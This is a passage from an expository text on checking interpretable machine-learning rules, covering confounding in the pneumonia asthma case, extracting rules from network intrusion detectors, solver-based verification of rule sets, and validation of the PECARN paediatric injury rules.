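An additive model of this kind has a graph for every variable, which can show a suspicious effect, while a rule learner prints only the rules it selects. In the 1997 study, one program generated 738 candidate rules, and a second chose between 90 and 427 of them, depending on how heavily it penalised missed deaths. A modest effect can easily be left out, especially if other rules already cover the same patients.

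So a missing chest-pain rule means only that the rule set does not use chest pain directly. The pattern may still be in the data, and another model trained on those data may depend on it. Although the asthma rule was good evidence that the neural network had a problem, finding no odd rules would have been only weak evidence that the network was safe. Length also makes the rules hard to read carefully, since the final rule sets averaged 204 rules with 475 conditions.

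The explanation for the chest-pain pattern is also a guess. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients received earlier and more aggressive care, and recommend further investigation before anyone edits the model. Their list of variables includes "history of chest pain", which suggests a patient already seeing a heart doctor. The 1997 list for the same patients has "pleuritic chest pain", a sharp pain on breathing in that pneumonia itself can cause. This pain might bring people to hospital early, or it might be more common among patients who were less ill to begin with. Nobody can tell which explanation is right by reading the model, and a reader who has only the later label may not consider that the patients might have been less ill.

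### Zeros that stand for something else

The additive model also exposed a fault in the records. Its graph for heart rate showed 91% of patients with a heart rate of zero. The hospital database used zero for both normal readings and missing ones, and it contained no heart rates between 40 and 120. It coded blood urea nitrogen, a kidney measurement, the same way. Patients without a recorded value had a lower risk, probably because doctors seldom order the test for someone who looks well.

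This coding is dangerous for induced rules because they use cut-offs. The rule "if heart rate is at most 39, predict low risk" would do well on these data, since nearly everyone it matches has a normal heart rate stored as zero. In an emergency department that enters real readings, the same rule would not match a healthy patient at 80 beats a minute, but it would predict low risk for a dying patient at 35.

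That rule is invented, but Ambrosino and colleagues printed one that looks real and has a similar problem. It assigns low risk to patients younger than 23 with a PO2 above 47.5. PO2 is the pressure of oxygen in the blood, and the project's own table puts the normal range at about 76 and above. A reading of 50 satisfies the rule but is dangerously low. If the program used the stored values unchanged, a young patient with healthy oxygen had a PO2 of zero and did not match. The rule would then cover only young patients with abnormal readings, who may have survived because the hospital gave them oxygen.

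The timing of the measurements causes a further mismatch. According to Cooper and colleagues, the database kept the most abnormal finding from a patient's first 48 hours in hospital. A doctor deciding whether to admit someone has only the first readings, which will often be milder, so the same rules would probably classify more patients as low risk than they did in the study.

### Five ways to deal with a misleading rule

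The simplest repair is to delete the asthma rule, but asthmatics would then be classified by the remaining rules. The pneumonia system combined its rules by a vote in which stronger rules counted for more, so a 40-year-old asthmatic who matched several low-risk rules about age and blood pressure would still come out as low risk. Some of the apparent accuracy of those rules may also come from asthmatics whom intensive care saved. Deletion is enough if the pattern is an accident of the sample, but not if the opposite of the rule is true.

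In that case someone can edit the rule so that asthma predicts high risk. The new rule should be labelled as hand-written. In a rule list it has to come before any rule that would call the same patient low risk, and in a voting system it needs enough weight to outvote such rules. Developers can't estimate that weight from the records, because the records don't show what happens to untreated asthmatics. The edited version will also tend to score worse on held-out patients, since most of the asthmatics in those records survived, so a developer who picks the version with the best test score will restore the dangerous rule.

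In a later account, Caruana recommends keeping variables like asthma in a model that people can read and edit, and rejects the seemingly cleaner option of dropping them, which Caruana and colleagues had mentioned as one possible repair for the neural network. The later advice is better for this dataset because a flexible model can reconstruct the missing asthma column exactly. Another column counts how many of ten listed diseases, including asthma, a patient has, so a patient with a count of one and a "no" for each of the other nine must have asthma. Wheezing gives a cruder clue. Without the asthma column, developers also lose the means to write a protective rule.

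Changing the outcome that a model predicts can remove part of the confounding. The 2005 study by Cooper and colleagues predicted "dire outcomes", which included death, severe complications, and admission to intensive care for respiratory failure, cardiac or respiratory arrest, or shock. Of the 79 patients in the test group with a dire outcome, 45 had not died. Under this definition, an asthmatic rescued from respiratory failure counts as a bad outcome. But early treatment may have kept other asthmatics from getting that ill, and they still look like low-risk patients. Counting every admission to intensive care would include more of these patients, but the model would then also learn whom doctors tend to send there. The study estimated that its neural network could save about $1.5 billion a year, still assuming that patients sent home would fare as they actually had, even if they had been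 in hospital.

The last option is to restrict the model's use. Developers can leave asthmatics out of the training data and have doctors decide about them without the model. This is probably the safest choice for a group already known to be a problem, but it does nothing for groups that nobody has noticed. Whether to keep the asthma pattern also depends on the model's purpose. Caruana points out that an insurer predicting deaths would want to keep it, because asthmatics will go on receiving the care that makes it true. The same pattern is dangerous in a system that decides which patients to admit.

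Better data would remove some of this guesswork. The most direct evidence would come from randomly assigning similar patients to different treatments, but withholding intensive care from seriously ill people for this purpose would usually be unethical.

### The same fault in network traffic

The way researchers stage and record attacks can confound network data, just as doctors can confound medical data. In *AI/ML for Network Security*, Jacobs, Beltiukov and colleagues (2022) built Trustee, a research prototype that extracts a decision tree from a black-box model. Trustee fits trees to the model's outputs, keeps one that agrees well with the other candidates, and can prune it to the branches that handle the most cases. The rules are therefore extracted from a model, and the detectors that Jacobs and colleagues examined were also published research prototypes.

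One detector used the first 784 bytes of each session to distinguish VPN traffic, which travels through an encrypted tunnel, from other traffic. Its precision and sensitivity were at least 99.9% in the original paper. Trustee's tree reproduced all of its test decisions using only three bytes, beginning with whether byte 49 was at most 17. The detector had learned a difference in how the recordings had been saved. About 90% of the VPN recordings lacked an opening block that all the others had, so byte 49 held different things in the two classes. In VPN recordings it usually held a protocol number, either 6 or 17. In the others it was part of a device's hardware address, which was usually a larger number.

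Jacobs and colleagues then overwrote the three bytes in the VPN recordings with values from the other class. According to the tree, the detector should have misclassified all of these recordings, but its F1, which combines precision and sensitivity, stayed at 0.955. It fell to 0.398 only when they scrambled the first 128 bytes. The detector had several shortcuts, and the tree showed only one set of them, even though it agreed perfectly with the detector on the test data. As with chest pain in the pneumonia project, readable rules showed only part of what a black box had learned.

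In another case, the extracted rule was sensible enough that a reader might have approved it, but the detector, a random forest, did not reliably follow it. Heartbleed is an attack that tricks a server into sending back part of its memory, and the tree recognised it by unusually large responses from the server. After removing that measurement, Jacobs and colleagues found that timing separated the attacks almost as well, because the attacker in the dataset never closed the connection. They then generated 1,000 new attacks that did close it, with responses about as large as before. The forest missed all 1,000, although the tree's rule would apparently have caught them.

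For a third detector, the tree pointed to the "time to live" field, a counter that starts at different values on Windows and Linux and drops at each router. The attacks in the training data came from outside the network and the harmless traffic from inside, so the detector could use the counter to tell them apart. Its F1 was 0.999 on that dataset but averaged 0.282 on traffic from a university campus, where it identified none of 1,344 denial-of-service attempts. The campus labels came from another detection system's alerts and may contain errors, but those alone are unlikely to explain so large a drop.

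These cases do not establish how common such problems are across the field. Jacobs and colleagues could examine only detectors with public code and data, and they warn that their small sample is not representative. Kumar and Thing (2024), in *Evaluating The Explainability of State-of-the-Art Machine Learning-based IoT Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, have since applied Trustee to detectors for internet-connected devices, together with SHAP, which estimates how much each input contributed to a single prediction. After reading the tree, it is useful to change the suspicious input, or collect new attacks without it, and see whether the detector's predictions change.

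### Who was in the data

Some problems are not visible in the rule itself. Obra, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Potential for Algorithmic Bias in Clinical Decision Instrument Development*, analysed all 690 clinical decision instruments that the website MDCalc offered in March 2023. These tools are deployed, but many are scores or plain calculations, and not all are induced. In the studies behind them, 73% of participants were White and 55% were male. Of the 374 instruments with usable figures on sex, 242 came from studies with more men than women. The typical instrument came from a study of about 850 people, and the smallest study had five.

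Only 13 of the 690 instruments (1.9%) use race or ethnicity as a variable. A reader can find those 13 by looking at the conditions, but it is harder to find the 177 whose outcome depended on following patients up after the first visit. For 70 of these, researchers had to contact at least some patients by phone or in person, which is harder with people who are poor, disabled or speak another language. The Canadian CT Head Rule study, for instance, left out patients whom the investigators could not reach. If the missing patients did worse than the others, the rule will look safer than it is, and a reader cannot tell this from its wording.

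Obra and colleagues note that race can bring the effects of unequal access to care into a prediction, but can also correct for poorer data about some groups, so the 13 instruments that use race are not necessarily the worst. Removing race without checking the results for each group has the same weakness as dropping asthma.

The study found potential for bias but did not measure whether any rule works less well for a particular group. It compared participants with the population of the United States, which is a rough standard for rules developed in many countries and meant for different patients. The study is most useful as a list of what to look up before adopting a rule: who took part, who dropped out, and how the researchers learned what happened to everyone else.

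### Whether reviewers notice

The asthma rule was easy to catch because it was short, it contradicted what everybody on the project believed, and the doctors could explain it as soon as someone asked. Other bad rules have gone unnoticed. Two of the project's papers present the oxygen rule as an ordinary example, and Alaswad and colleagues called their heart disease rules medically intuitive although some appear to be reversed.

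Reviewers often judge a rule by how plausible it sounds, which can mislead them. Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim tested how a rule's length affects its plausibility in *On cognitive preferences and the plausibility of rule-based models* (2020). From about 3,000 judgments by online workers, they found no strong preference for shorter rules, and in some subject areas a weak preference for longer ones. They link this to the conjunction fallacy, in which people judge a detailed description to be more likely than a general one that includes it. If the pneumonia rule had read "if the patient has asthma, is under 50 and has normal blood pressure, predict low risk", it would have sounded quite reasonable, but following it would have sent asthmatics home.

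Readers can also misunderstand a rule's wording. In a 2021 paper, Kliegr, Bahník and Fürnkranz reviewed twenty cognitive biases that might affect people reading rules. One is that people sometimes take "and" to mean "or", so a rule that requires two conditions seems to cover everyone who meets either one. Most of their evidence came from general psychology, and they called for experiments on rules themselves.

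Neither paper measured how often a doctor or a security analyst catches a rule that is known to be wrong. An experiment could do that by planting bad rules among good ones. In the meantime, reviewers can rely less on surprise by writing down, before they see any rules, whether each variable should raise or lower the risk, and then checking every rule that contradicts what they wrote. For rules that predict low risk, they can also ask what treatment the matching patients received, even when the rule sounds right.

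## Checking that the rules mean what they appear to say

Suppose a hospital uses two rules for patients with a chest infection:

- If oxygen saturation is below 92%, then admit.
- If the patient is under 40 and has no fever, then discharge.

A 30-year-old with no fever and a saturation of 90% matches both, so the rules have a negative overlap.

In a rule list, the first matching rule applies, so reordering the rules can change what they mean without changing their wording. Suppose one rule admits patients with an oxygen saturation below 92%, and another discharges patients who are under 40 and have no fever. If the admission rule comes first, the hospital admits a patient who matches both, and the discharge rule in effect means "under 40, no fever and a saturation of at least 92%". If the discharge rule comes first, that patient goes home, and the admission rule applies only to people who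 are 40 or older or have a fever.

A rule set often has a hidden order. Yang and van Leeuwen (2024) point out in *Probabilistic Truly Unordered Rule Sets* that many programs rank the matching rules by a measure such as accuracy and follow the highest. If the discharge rule was right for 95% of its training patients and the admission rule for 60%, the 30-year-old goes home. Yang and van Leeuwen consider this even harder to trace than a list, because the ranking does not appear in the printed rules.

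The default rule can also change what the other rules do. A 60-year-old with a fever and a saturation of 95% matches neither rule, so the default decides the outcome. If the default is "discharge" and the admission rule comes first, the program discharges everyone with a saturation of at least 92%, and the discharge rule has no effect. If the discharge rule comes first, that rule's only effect is to send home young patients with a saturation below 92%.

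### Putting the questions to a solver

Few people could find every conflict among two hundred rules, so Siala and colleagues use a SAT solver, a program that either finds a way to make a set of logical statements all true or proves that there is none. The solver also receives background knowledge, such as the fact that a saturation below 88% is also below 92%. It can then perform four kinds of check, each by searching for a possible patient who meets certain conditions.

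| Check | The solver looks for a possible patient who... | If there is one |
|---|---|---|
| Negative overlap | matches two rules with different predictions | the rules conflict |
| Reachable default | matches no rule | the default rule can decide a case |
| Redundant rule | matches this rule and no other rule for the same class | the rule is needed |
| Redundant condition | fails this condition, meets the rule's other conditions, and matches no other rule for the same class | the condition is needed |

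A rule that admits patients over 70 with a saturation below 88% is redundant here, because the admission rule already covers them. Redundant conditions within a rule can be harder to see. One path in the decision tree for feverish babies classifies a baby as not low risk if the urine is negative and the neutrophil count is 4,090 or more. The urine condition is redundant, because babies with infected urine are not low risk either. A parent who hears that a baby is "not low risk because the urine is clean and the neutrophils are high" would reasonably wonder why clean urine counts against the baby. Three of the nine conditions in that small tree are redundant in this way.

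Deleting rules that the solver identifies as redundant is safe only if the rule set has no negative overlaps. Siala and colleagues define redundancy by which cases the rules for each class match, and they show that two equivalent sets make the same predictions when no rules conflict. In a voting system like the one in the pneumonia project, a redundant rule still adds a vote, so deleting it can change a decision. The order of deletions also matters, because two rules can each be redundant only as long as the other remains.

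The results also depend on the solver's background knowledge. A rule about pregnancy and a rule about prostate cancer will appear to overlap unless that knowledge includes the fact that no patient has both. Omitting a true fact like this produces conflicts that can never happen, but adding a false one is worse because it hides real conflicts.

### When the matching rule is explanation enough

If a patient asks why the program discharged her, the natural answer is the rule she matched. Siala and colleagues work out when that answer is correct. They define an explanation strictly, as a set of the patient's values that guarantees the prediction whatever her other values are. An explanation is minimal if removing any one of its values would lose the guarantee.

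For the 30-year-old, "under 40 and no fever" fails this test if the admission rule takes priority, because a low saturation would reverse the decision. Siala and colleagues prove that the values used in a matching rule guarantee the prediction if no overlapping rule predicts something else. If the rule set has no negative overlaps and the matching rule has no redundant conditions, the explanation is also minimal. Their proofs cover conditions that test for a particular value, such as "colour is blue". The check also has to include the default rule, because if it predicts the same class as the matching rule, some of the matching rule's conditions may be unnecessary.

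Without those properties, someone has to compute the explanation, which can be too hard to do by hand. Siala and colleagues left rule lists out of their study because earlier work had shown that finding a minimal explanation for a list is NP-hard, meaning no known method is fast in every case.

They then tested rule sets and trees that common software had induced from public datasets, with a limit of one hour for each model. About half of all pairs of rules with different predictions overlapped in the rule sets from Orange, a free data-mining program, compared with about 99% in those from Boomer. Boomer's rules overlap by design, because it adds up the scores of many rules to gain accuracy, a technique known as boosting. The overlap is therefore not a defect, but a single Boomer rule can't be read as a decision.

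The figure for Orange also needs care, because its rules had at most about three conditions each, and short rules are more likely to test different variables. Two rules that test different variables always overlap unless the background knowledge prevents it, and the background knowledge in this experiment covered only the arithmetic of the cut-offs, with no facts about the subject. The percentages also count pairs of rules, not the real cases in which rules conflicted. The number of cases matters more to someone deciding whether to use a rule set, and it is easy to get from past records.

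Decision trees can't have overlapping rules, but they can have redundant conditions, like "urine negative" above. Of 196 classification trees from scikit-learn, a widely used Python library, the check ran out of time on 21. The other 175 all had redundant conditions, which made up a third of the conditions on average. Among 177 provably optimal trees from another program, 135 had redundant conditions, which made up about 10% of the conditions in those trees.

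Conflicts also occur among rules meant only as explanations. The Anchors method explains a single decision of a black-box model by extracting a rule. Siala and colleagues collected such rules for four kinds of model on three datasets and found that between 0.25% and 9.4% of rule pairs were contradictory in each of the twelve combinations. Two people could each receive a clear rule explaining the decision about them, even though the two rules give opposite answers for some third person.

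### Rules that overlap but should agree

Yang and van Leeuwen's method, TURS ("truly unordered rule sets"), allows rules to overlap and makes the overlapping rules agree. Each rule predicts a probability. If a patient matches several rules, the predicted probability is the share of positives among all training patients who matched at least one of those rules.

Suppose 100 training patients matched the admission rule and 60 of them needed hospital care, while 400 matched the discharge rule and 20 of them needed it. Ten of these patients matched both rules, and eight of those ten needed care. Together the rules matched 490 patients, of whom 72 needed care, so TURS gives the 30-year-old a risk of 15%, even though 80% of the patients who matched both rules, as he does, needed care.

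The poor fit to his case has a purpose. TURS searches for the rule set that gives the shortest combined description of the rules and the outcomes, much like RIPPER's stopping test. Rules that overlap and disagree fit the outcomes badly and lengthen the description, so the search tends to avoid them. Yang and van Leeuwen chose not to estimate the risk from the ten patients alone because overlaps are often too small for a reliable estimate. Using that estimate would also mean that neither rule's printed probability applied to those patients. TURS discourages disagreement but doesn't forbid it, so the solver's check for negative overlap is still worth running on the result.

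Yang, van der Meijden and colleagues (2025) applied TURS to intensive care in *Interpretable machine learning for identifying ICU readmission risk in subgroups*. They wanted to predict which patients would return within seven days of moving to an ordinary ward. From 9,737 training patients at Leiden University Medical Center and 550 variables, TURS induced five rules:

| Rule | Risk of return | Patients |
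|---|---|---|
| 1. Highest urea at least 12.1, and median breathing rate in the last 24 hours at least 23.5 | 22.3% | 494 |
| 2. Longest clotting time at least 43.1, and average urea at least 16.338 | 19.9% | 548 |
| 3. Average white-cell count in the last 24 hours at least 20.81 | 16.2% | 464 |
| 4. At least six potassium measurements in the first 24 hours, and no heart or chest surgery | 13.1% | 1,979 |
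| 5. At least two platelet measurements in the first 24 hours, last urea below 9.2, and heart or chest surgery | 1.9% | 3,922 |
| Default: none of the above | 5.9% | 3,220 |

The counts add up to 890 more than the number of training patients, so many patients matched more than one rule. Much of this overlap is probably between rules 1 and 2, which both involve high urea and give similar risks. But rules 1 and 5 can also overlap. For a heart-surgery patient whose urea peaked at 15 and fell to 8, and who is breathing 25 times a minute, rule 1 gives a risk of 22.3% and rule 5 gives 1.9%. If few training patients matched both, TURS would estimate this patient's risk at about 4%, because rule 5 covers so many more people. A hospital might well prefer to use the higher of the two risks. Yang and colleagues report that overlapping rules in a large benchmark agreed so closely that one could pick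 any of them at random, but this describes typical overlaps and doesn't guarantee agreement for every patient.

On 2,435 other patients from the same hospital, the five rules had an AUROC of 0.705. CART reached 0.686 with 27 rules, and an older rule learner, CN2, reached 0.647 with 846. The random forest (0.727) and XGBoost (0.752) had higher AUROCs. The rule set is a research prototype, and according to ICT&Health's *Explainable AI helps doctors assess safe ICU discharge* (2026), doctors do not yet use it in practice.

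People have misread even these five rules. ICT&Health describes a group whose white-cell count "rises substantially" in the last 24 hours and who are more than three times as likely to return as the average patient. Rule 3 tests whether the average count is high, so a patient whose count is falling from 30 to 22 also matches. Patients who match the rule have a 16.2% risk of returning, about 2.4 times the overall rate of 6.7%. The journal article itself describes rule 5, which requires at least two platelet measurements, as "frequent" measurements in one place and as a low number of them in another.

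### Proving something about every possible case

Some questions concern the whole classifier. After someone edits the asthma rule in a pneumonia system, for example, the hospital may want to know that asthma can never lower the predicted risk, whichever other rules a patient matches. A classifier is monotone in a variable if raising that variable, with everything else unchanged, never lowers the predicted risk. Reading the infant rule is enough to see that a higher neutrophil count can never move a baby from high risk to low risk, but a classifier that adds up the scores of hundreds of rules needs a proof.

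*Learning Security Classifiers with Verified Global Robustness Properties* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2021) describes such a check on a research prototype made of induced rules. One of the prototype's tasks was to recognise web pages that secretly use a visitor's computer to mine cryptocurrency. These pages often run several background processes, called web workers, so having more of them should never make a page look less suspicious. In a worked example, each matching rule adds a positive or negative number to the page's score. A solver searches for two pages that differ only in their number of web workers, where the page with more workers scores lower. It finds that a page with three workers scores lower than one with a single worker. The training program adjusts the rules to correct this pair while losing as little accuracy as it can, and the solver searches again. When the solver proves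 that no such pair exists, extra workers cannot lower the score of any possible page, including kinds of page absent from the data.

The same method can prove other properties. For a classifier of Twitter spam accounts, one property was that a spammer detected with high confidence could not escape by changing any single feature that is easy to change, such as the length of the profile text. Enforcing five properties at once lowered sensitivity from 87.0% to 81.6% and raised the share of genuine accounts wrongly flagged from 2.3% to 2.4%. Training usually took about 29 hours instead of a minute. For the mining pages, enforcing four properties together raised the false-alarm rate from 0.3% to 3.2%, which could be a serious problem where almost all pages are harmless. The proof covers only the evasions that the properties describe, and a spammer can still try others.

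Later work has found that models without such proofs often break reasonable requirements. In *Glitches in Decision Tree Ensemble Models*, Chandra, Gupta and colleagues (2025) searched for places where a small, steady increase in one variable makes the prediction jump one way and then back, and found such places in almost every tree ensemble they examined. In a model they trained to detect breast cancer, the predicted chance of a malignant tumour dropped sharply and then rose again as a measure of deformed cells increased slightly. Three oncologists independently confirmed that this was an anomaly. A monotone model cannot have such jumps, but monotonicity is the wrong requirement for a variable like heart rate, where both very low and very high values are dangerous.

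The most detailed recent account of how meeting such requirements reduces accuracy comes from earthquake engineering. Kumar (2026), in *Formal verification of tree-based machine learning models for lateral spreading*, studied models that predict where the ground will slide sideways in an earthquake, using data from 7,291 sites in Christchurch. An XGBoost model with 82.5% accuracy broke all four requirements, including that stronger shaking should never lower the predicted risk. Forcing the model to be monotone fixed that one but cut accuracy to 69.3%, not far above the 58% that always predicting "no sliding" would achieve. The model still broke a requirement involving two variables together, that a site far from any riverbank or similar edge should not count as dangerous when shaking is weak. Only four sites in the data met that description, so ordinary testing would barely have checked this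 case. None of 33 versions of the model met all the requirements with an accuracy above 80%.

Medical rules may not lose as much accuracy. But a large loss suggests that the model was getting some of its accuracy from patterns that experts consider impossible. Either the accuracy on held-out cases was partly misleading or the experts' requirement was wrong, and a proof cannot settle which.

The stated requirement also has to be correct. In the pneumonia data, the count of a patient's diseases includes asthma, so a solver that switches asthma from "no" to "yes" must also raise the count by one. Otherwise it compares two patients who cannot both exist.

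Solvers can check hand-written rules as readily as induced ones. *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (2026) uses a solver to check rules that rate how feasible an attack on an AI system is. The solver checks that every permitted input gets a rating and that stronger protection never raises the feasibility rating. When a check fails, the solver produces an input that shows the fault, which is easier to discuss with a colleague than a general suspicion. These checks will miss a rule that is logically sound but medically misleading unless someone thinks to write the requirement it breaks.

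### When there are too many rules to read

The rule sets from Orange had 175 rules on average. A set that size, split evenly between two classes, has about 7,700 pairs of rules that could conflict. If half of them do, a reviewer has more than 3,800 conflicts to examine. IDSForge, an intrusion-detection system, needed 15,850 rules for one dataset, which makes more than 125 million pairs. Each rule may be readable, but nobody can check the whole set by reading it. Solvers can check much more than a reader can, although checking exceeded the one-hour limit for 12 of the 127 rule sets from Orange.

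A graph can at least show which variables a large rule set relies on. Sirocchi and Verda draw each variable as a dot and join two variables with a line if they are used together in the same rules. To measure how much a variable matters to a rule, they delete the rule's conditions on that variable and count how many more wrong cases the rule then matches. A line is thick if both variables matter in at least one rule that matches many cases of its own class and few of the other. Variables that matter more overall have larger dots.

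Sirocchi and Verda drew these graphs for four sets of rules that predict diabetes from the records of 768 people. Blood glucose had the largest dot in all four. Age and body mass index mattered mostly in combination with glucose, which a simple ranking of variables would not have shown. RIPPER's rules relied more on glucose combined with the number of pregnancies, while a decision tree's rules relied more on glucose combined with age or body mass index, although both sets were learned from the same records. The clinical interpretation is Sirocchi and Verda's own, and Verda works for the company that makes one of the four tools.

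Sirocchi and Verda also calculate a distance between two graphs. They suggest that a hospital replacing its rules could choose the new set whose graph is closest to the old one, so that explanations stay familiar. The distance would show whether a new set relied on different variables. But the graph leaves out the cut-offs and the direction of each effect. An update that moved the glucose cut-off might reclassify many patients while barely changing the graph. If someone swapped "disease" and "no disease" in both the data and the rules, as may have happened with the language models' heart disease rules, the overall graph would stay the same.

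A ranked list of conflicts between rules is probably more useful than a picture. Reviewers can use a solver to find the overlapping pairs, then count how many past cases fall into each overlap. If time is short, they can start with the conflicts that affect the most patients, or the ones where a wrong choice would do the most harm.

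## Testing a rule on new patients

A rule has to be tested on patients whose data were not used to build it, because logical checks cannot show whether it will hold for the next patient. Some kinds of test are much more demanding than others. One rule for injured children, from PECARN, the research network behind the infant rule, has been through most kinds of test, and some hospitals already use it.

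Holmes, Lillis and colleagues (2013), in *Identifying children at very low risk of clinically important blunt abdominal injuries*, enrolled 12,044 children in 20 emergency departments after a blow to the trunk. Of these, 203 had an abdominal injury that needed prompt treatment, such as surgery or a blood transfusion. Recursive partitioning induced a rule with seven conditions, given here in order of importance:

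*If the child has no injury to the abdominal wall (including a seat belt mark), and a Glasgow Coma Scale score above 13, and no abdominal tenderness, and no injury to the chest wall, and no abdominal pain, and no decreased breath sounds, and no vomiting, then predict very low risk.*

The Glasgow Coma Scale rates consciousness from 3 to 15. A doctor can check all seven conditions without a blood test or a scan.

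| | Injury needing prompt treatment | No such injury | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 197 | 6,813 | 7,010 |
| Very low risk | 6 | 5,028 | 5,034 |
| Total | 203 | 11,841 | 12,044 |

The rule's sensitivity is 97% (95% confidence interval 94 to 99%) and its specificity is 42.5%. Its negative predictive value is 99.9%, largely because such injuries are rare; a doctor who called every child very low risk would have been right 98.3% of the time. The injury rates are more informative. One child in 839 has such an injury in the group the rule classes as very low risk, compared with one in 59 overall.

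### What the rule decides

The rule identifies children at very low risk, but a child it flags does not necessarily need a CT scan. Only 2.8% of flagged children had an injury that needed prompt treatment, and vomiting alone is enough to flag a child. Physician's Weekly quotes Holmes as saying that the rule does not mandate which children should have an abdominal scan.

Doctors in the study scanned 5,179 of the children. If they had scanned every flagged child and nobody else, they would have done 7,010 scans, about a third more. The rule could reduce scanning among the children it does not flag. They received 23% of the 5,179 scans, or about 1,190, and most of those were probably unnecessary.

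Ugalde, Chaudhari and colleagues (2022), writing about rules for CT use in children with blunt abdominal or head injuries, put the lifetime risk of cancer from one abdominal scan in childhood at up to 1 in 485. At that rate, 1,190 scans would cause two or three cancers. A rule that missed many serious injuries would soon do more harm than that, so the case for using this one depends on its sensitivity. As with the infant rule, sensitivity is also the least certain figure, because it is based on only 203 of the 12,044 children.

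### Rebuilding the rule with other methods

The 97% comes from the same children used to derive the rule. The easiest way to get a less optimistic figure is internal validation, which tests the rule on held-out patients from the same study. *Predictability and stability testing to assess clinical decision instrument performance for children* (Kornblith, Singh and colleagues, 2022) combines internal validation with stability testing, which repeats the derivation with other reasonable choices to see what stays the same.

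Kornblith and colleagues trained several learning methods on data from 7,985 of the PECARN children and held back the other 4,059 for testing, of whom 70 had an injury that needed prompt treatment. The rival models were all research prototypes, including RuleFit, which adds up weighted rules. The comparison gave sensitivity five times the weight of specificity.

| Method | Sensitivity, children used for building | Sensitivity, held-out children | Specificity, held-out children |
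|---|---|---|---|
| Original PECARN rule | 98% | 94% | 41% |
| RuleFit | 95% | 97% | 33% |
| CART rule list | 94% | 91% | 28% |
| Bayesian rule list | 89% | 90% | 58% |
| CART decision tree | 95% | 84% | 56% |
| Iterative random forest | 98% | 71% | 68% |

The random forest looked best on the children whose data were used to build it, with the highest specificity and a sensitivity equal to the PECARN rule's. On the held-out children, it missed about 20 of the 70 injuries, while the decision tree missed about 11. Each missed injury lowers sensitivity by 1.4 percentage points, so the differences in sensitivity between the Bayesian rule list, the CART rule list and the PECARN rule reflect only a few children.

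The PECARN rule also had an advantage over the alternatives, because Holmes and colleagues had derived it from all 12,044 children, including the ones Kornblith and colleagues held back. The rule missed two children in the first group and four in the second, and its apparent drop from 98% to 94% reflects only how those six children were split.

To test the conditions, Kornblith and colleagues counted how often each one appeared across the models. They also shuffled each variable's values among the children to see how much worse the predictions became. Abdominal wall injury, a Glasgow score below 14, and abdominal tenderness stood out. The team then tested the conditions on a second dataset, which another research group had collected from 2,188 children at 14 other trauma centres. These three conditions identified 60 of the 62 injuries that needed prompt treatment, as many as all seven did.

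The other four conditions also flag many uninjured children, but dropping them would mean missing more injuries. In the original data, the three conditions alone missed 17 of the 203 injured children, while the full rule missed six. Kornblith and colleagues consider that increase unacceptable.

The four extra conditions found 11 injuries in one dataset and none in the other. If they catch 5.4% of injuries in general (11 of 203), the chance that they would add none among 62 is about 3%, so bad luck is a possible but weak explanation. The children in the second dataset may have been more obviously hurt. More of them had been in car crashes (46% against 32%), and more had an injury needing prompt treatment (2.8% against 1.7%). The result may also reflect how rules are built, since the last conditions are fitted to the few cases that the earlier ones leave, and part of their gain is usually luck.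 Until there is a larger study, keeping all seven conditions is safer.

Kornblith and colleagues report that the models ranked in the same order on held-out PECARN children as on the outside children. The whole exercise ran on a laptop, and building the models took less than ten minutes. It is a cheap way to discard a fragile rule before anyone pays for a large study, although the team says it cannot replace one.

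### One set of outside patients, two papers

The test on the 2,188 outside children was an external validation, and the PECARN rule did as well there as it had in its original setting. *Multicenter external validation of the Pediatric Emergency Care Applied Research Network rule* (2025) also reports 60 of 62 injuries found, but almost certainly in the same children, since it too covers 2,188 children with an average age of 7.8 at 14 trauma centres. The two papers should therefore count as one successful validation. The exact 95% interval for 60 out of 62 runs from 88.8 to 99.6%, and the second paper does not narrow it. The papers differ on specificity, with 44% in one and 46.6% in the other, probably because they matched the variables to the rule differently.

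The 2025 paper also reports how many abdominal injuries of any kind the rule found, including those that needed no prompt treatment. It found 227 of 261, or 87%, and most often missed liver lacerations. Nearly all the children with a missed injury had an abnormal blood test or X-ray, and the paper recommends adding those tests for doctors who want to find every injury. Holmes and colleagues did not design the rule to find injuries that heal without intervention, so these misses do not mean it had become less accurate. But a parent who hears "very low risk" may well think it means the child has no abdominal injury.

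The same problem affects PECARN's rules for head injuries. According to NEJM Journal Watch, the network derived and validated them on 42,412 children, with one rule for those under two and another for older children. In *Comparison of predictive tools for management of paediatric mild TBI* (Wickbom, Thornberg and colleagues, 2025), a study of 3,012 Scandinavian children, the rule for older children found only 74% of significant injuries visible on a scan. But PECARN built the rule to find injuries that lead to death, surgery, a long period on a ventilator or at least two nights in hospital. Only two of the Scandinavian children needed neurosurgery. The study also seems to have applied the rule to the whole group, 29% of whom were under two, since the 74% corresponds to 20 of all 27 children with such findings. It helps to check that a study used the same outcome and the same kind of patient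 before taking a poor result as evidence against a rule.

### Writing down the findings before the scan

Both papers on the 2,188 children applied the rule to existing records. In a prospective validation, researchers fix the rule first and then enrol new patients, so that doctors record each of the rule's conditions before anyone knows the outcome. Otherwise a doctor who has already seen a torn spleen on the scan may remember the abdomen as more tender than it seemed.

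*PECARN prediction rules for CT imaging of children presenting to the emergency* (2024) reports such a study of the abdominal rule and both head rules, at six children's emergency departments in California and Texas. Doctors recorded the rules' conditions on a form before they saw any CT results. The researchers could not ethically require a scan for every child, so they contacted the families of children who had gone home, and searched medical records when they could not reach a family.

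| | Abdominal rule | Head rule, under 2 | Head rule, 2 and over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children | 7,542 | 5,647 | 14,352 |
| Serious injuries found | 145 of 145 | 42 of 42 | 168 of 170 |
| Sensitivity (published 95% interval) | 100% (98.0 to 100) | 100% (93.1 to 100) | 98.8% (95.8 to 99.9) |
| Children called very low risk | 3,488 | 2,940 | 6,017 |
| Specificity | 47.2% | 52.5% | 42.4% |
| Share of children whom doctors scanned | 32.4% | 20.8% | 35.5% |

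Both children whom the head rule missed stayed in hospital for observation, and neither needed surgery. The abdominal rule had missed six injuries in the study that produced it, but it missed none among new patients, and its specificity was slightly higher.

The study's funder, the American child health institute NICHD, overstated this result. Its summary, *Prediction strategies may reduce inappropriate CT scans for children and youth*, says that the abdominal rule predicted 100% of the children with serious injuries and 100% of the 3,488 without. But 7,397 children had no serious injury, and the rule called 3,488 of them very low risk and flagged the other 3,909. The summary presents a perfect negative predictive value as though it were a perfect specificity. This makes the rule sound as if it never raises a false alarm, although it flagged more than half of all children.

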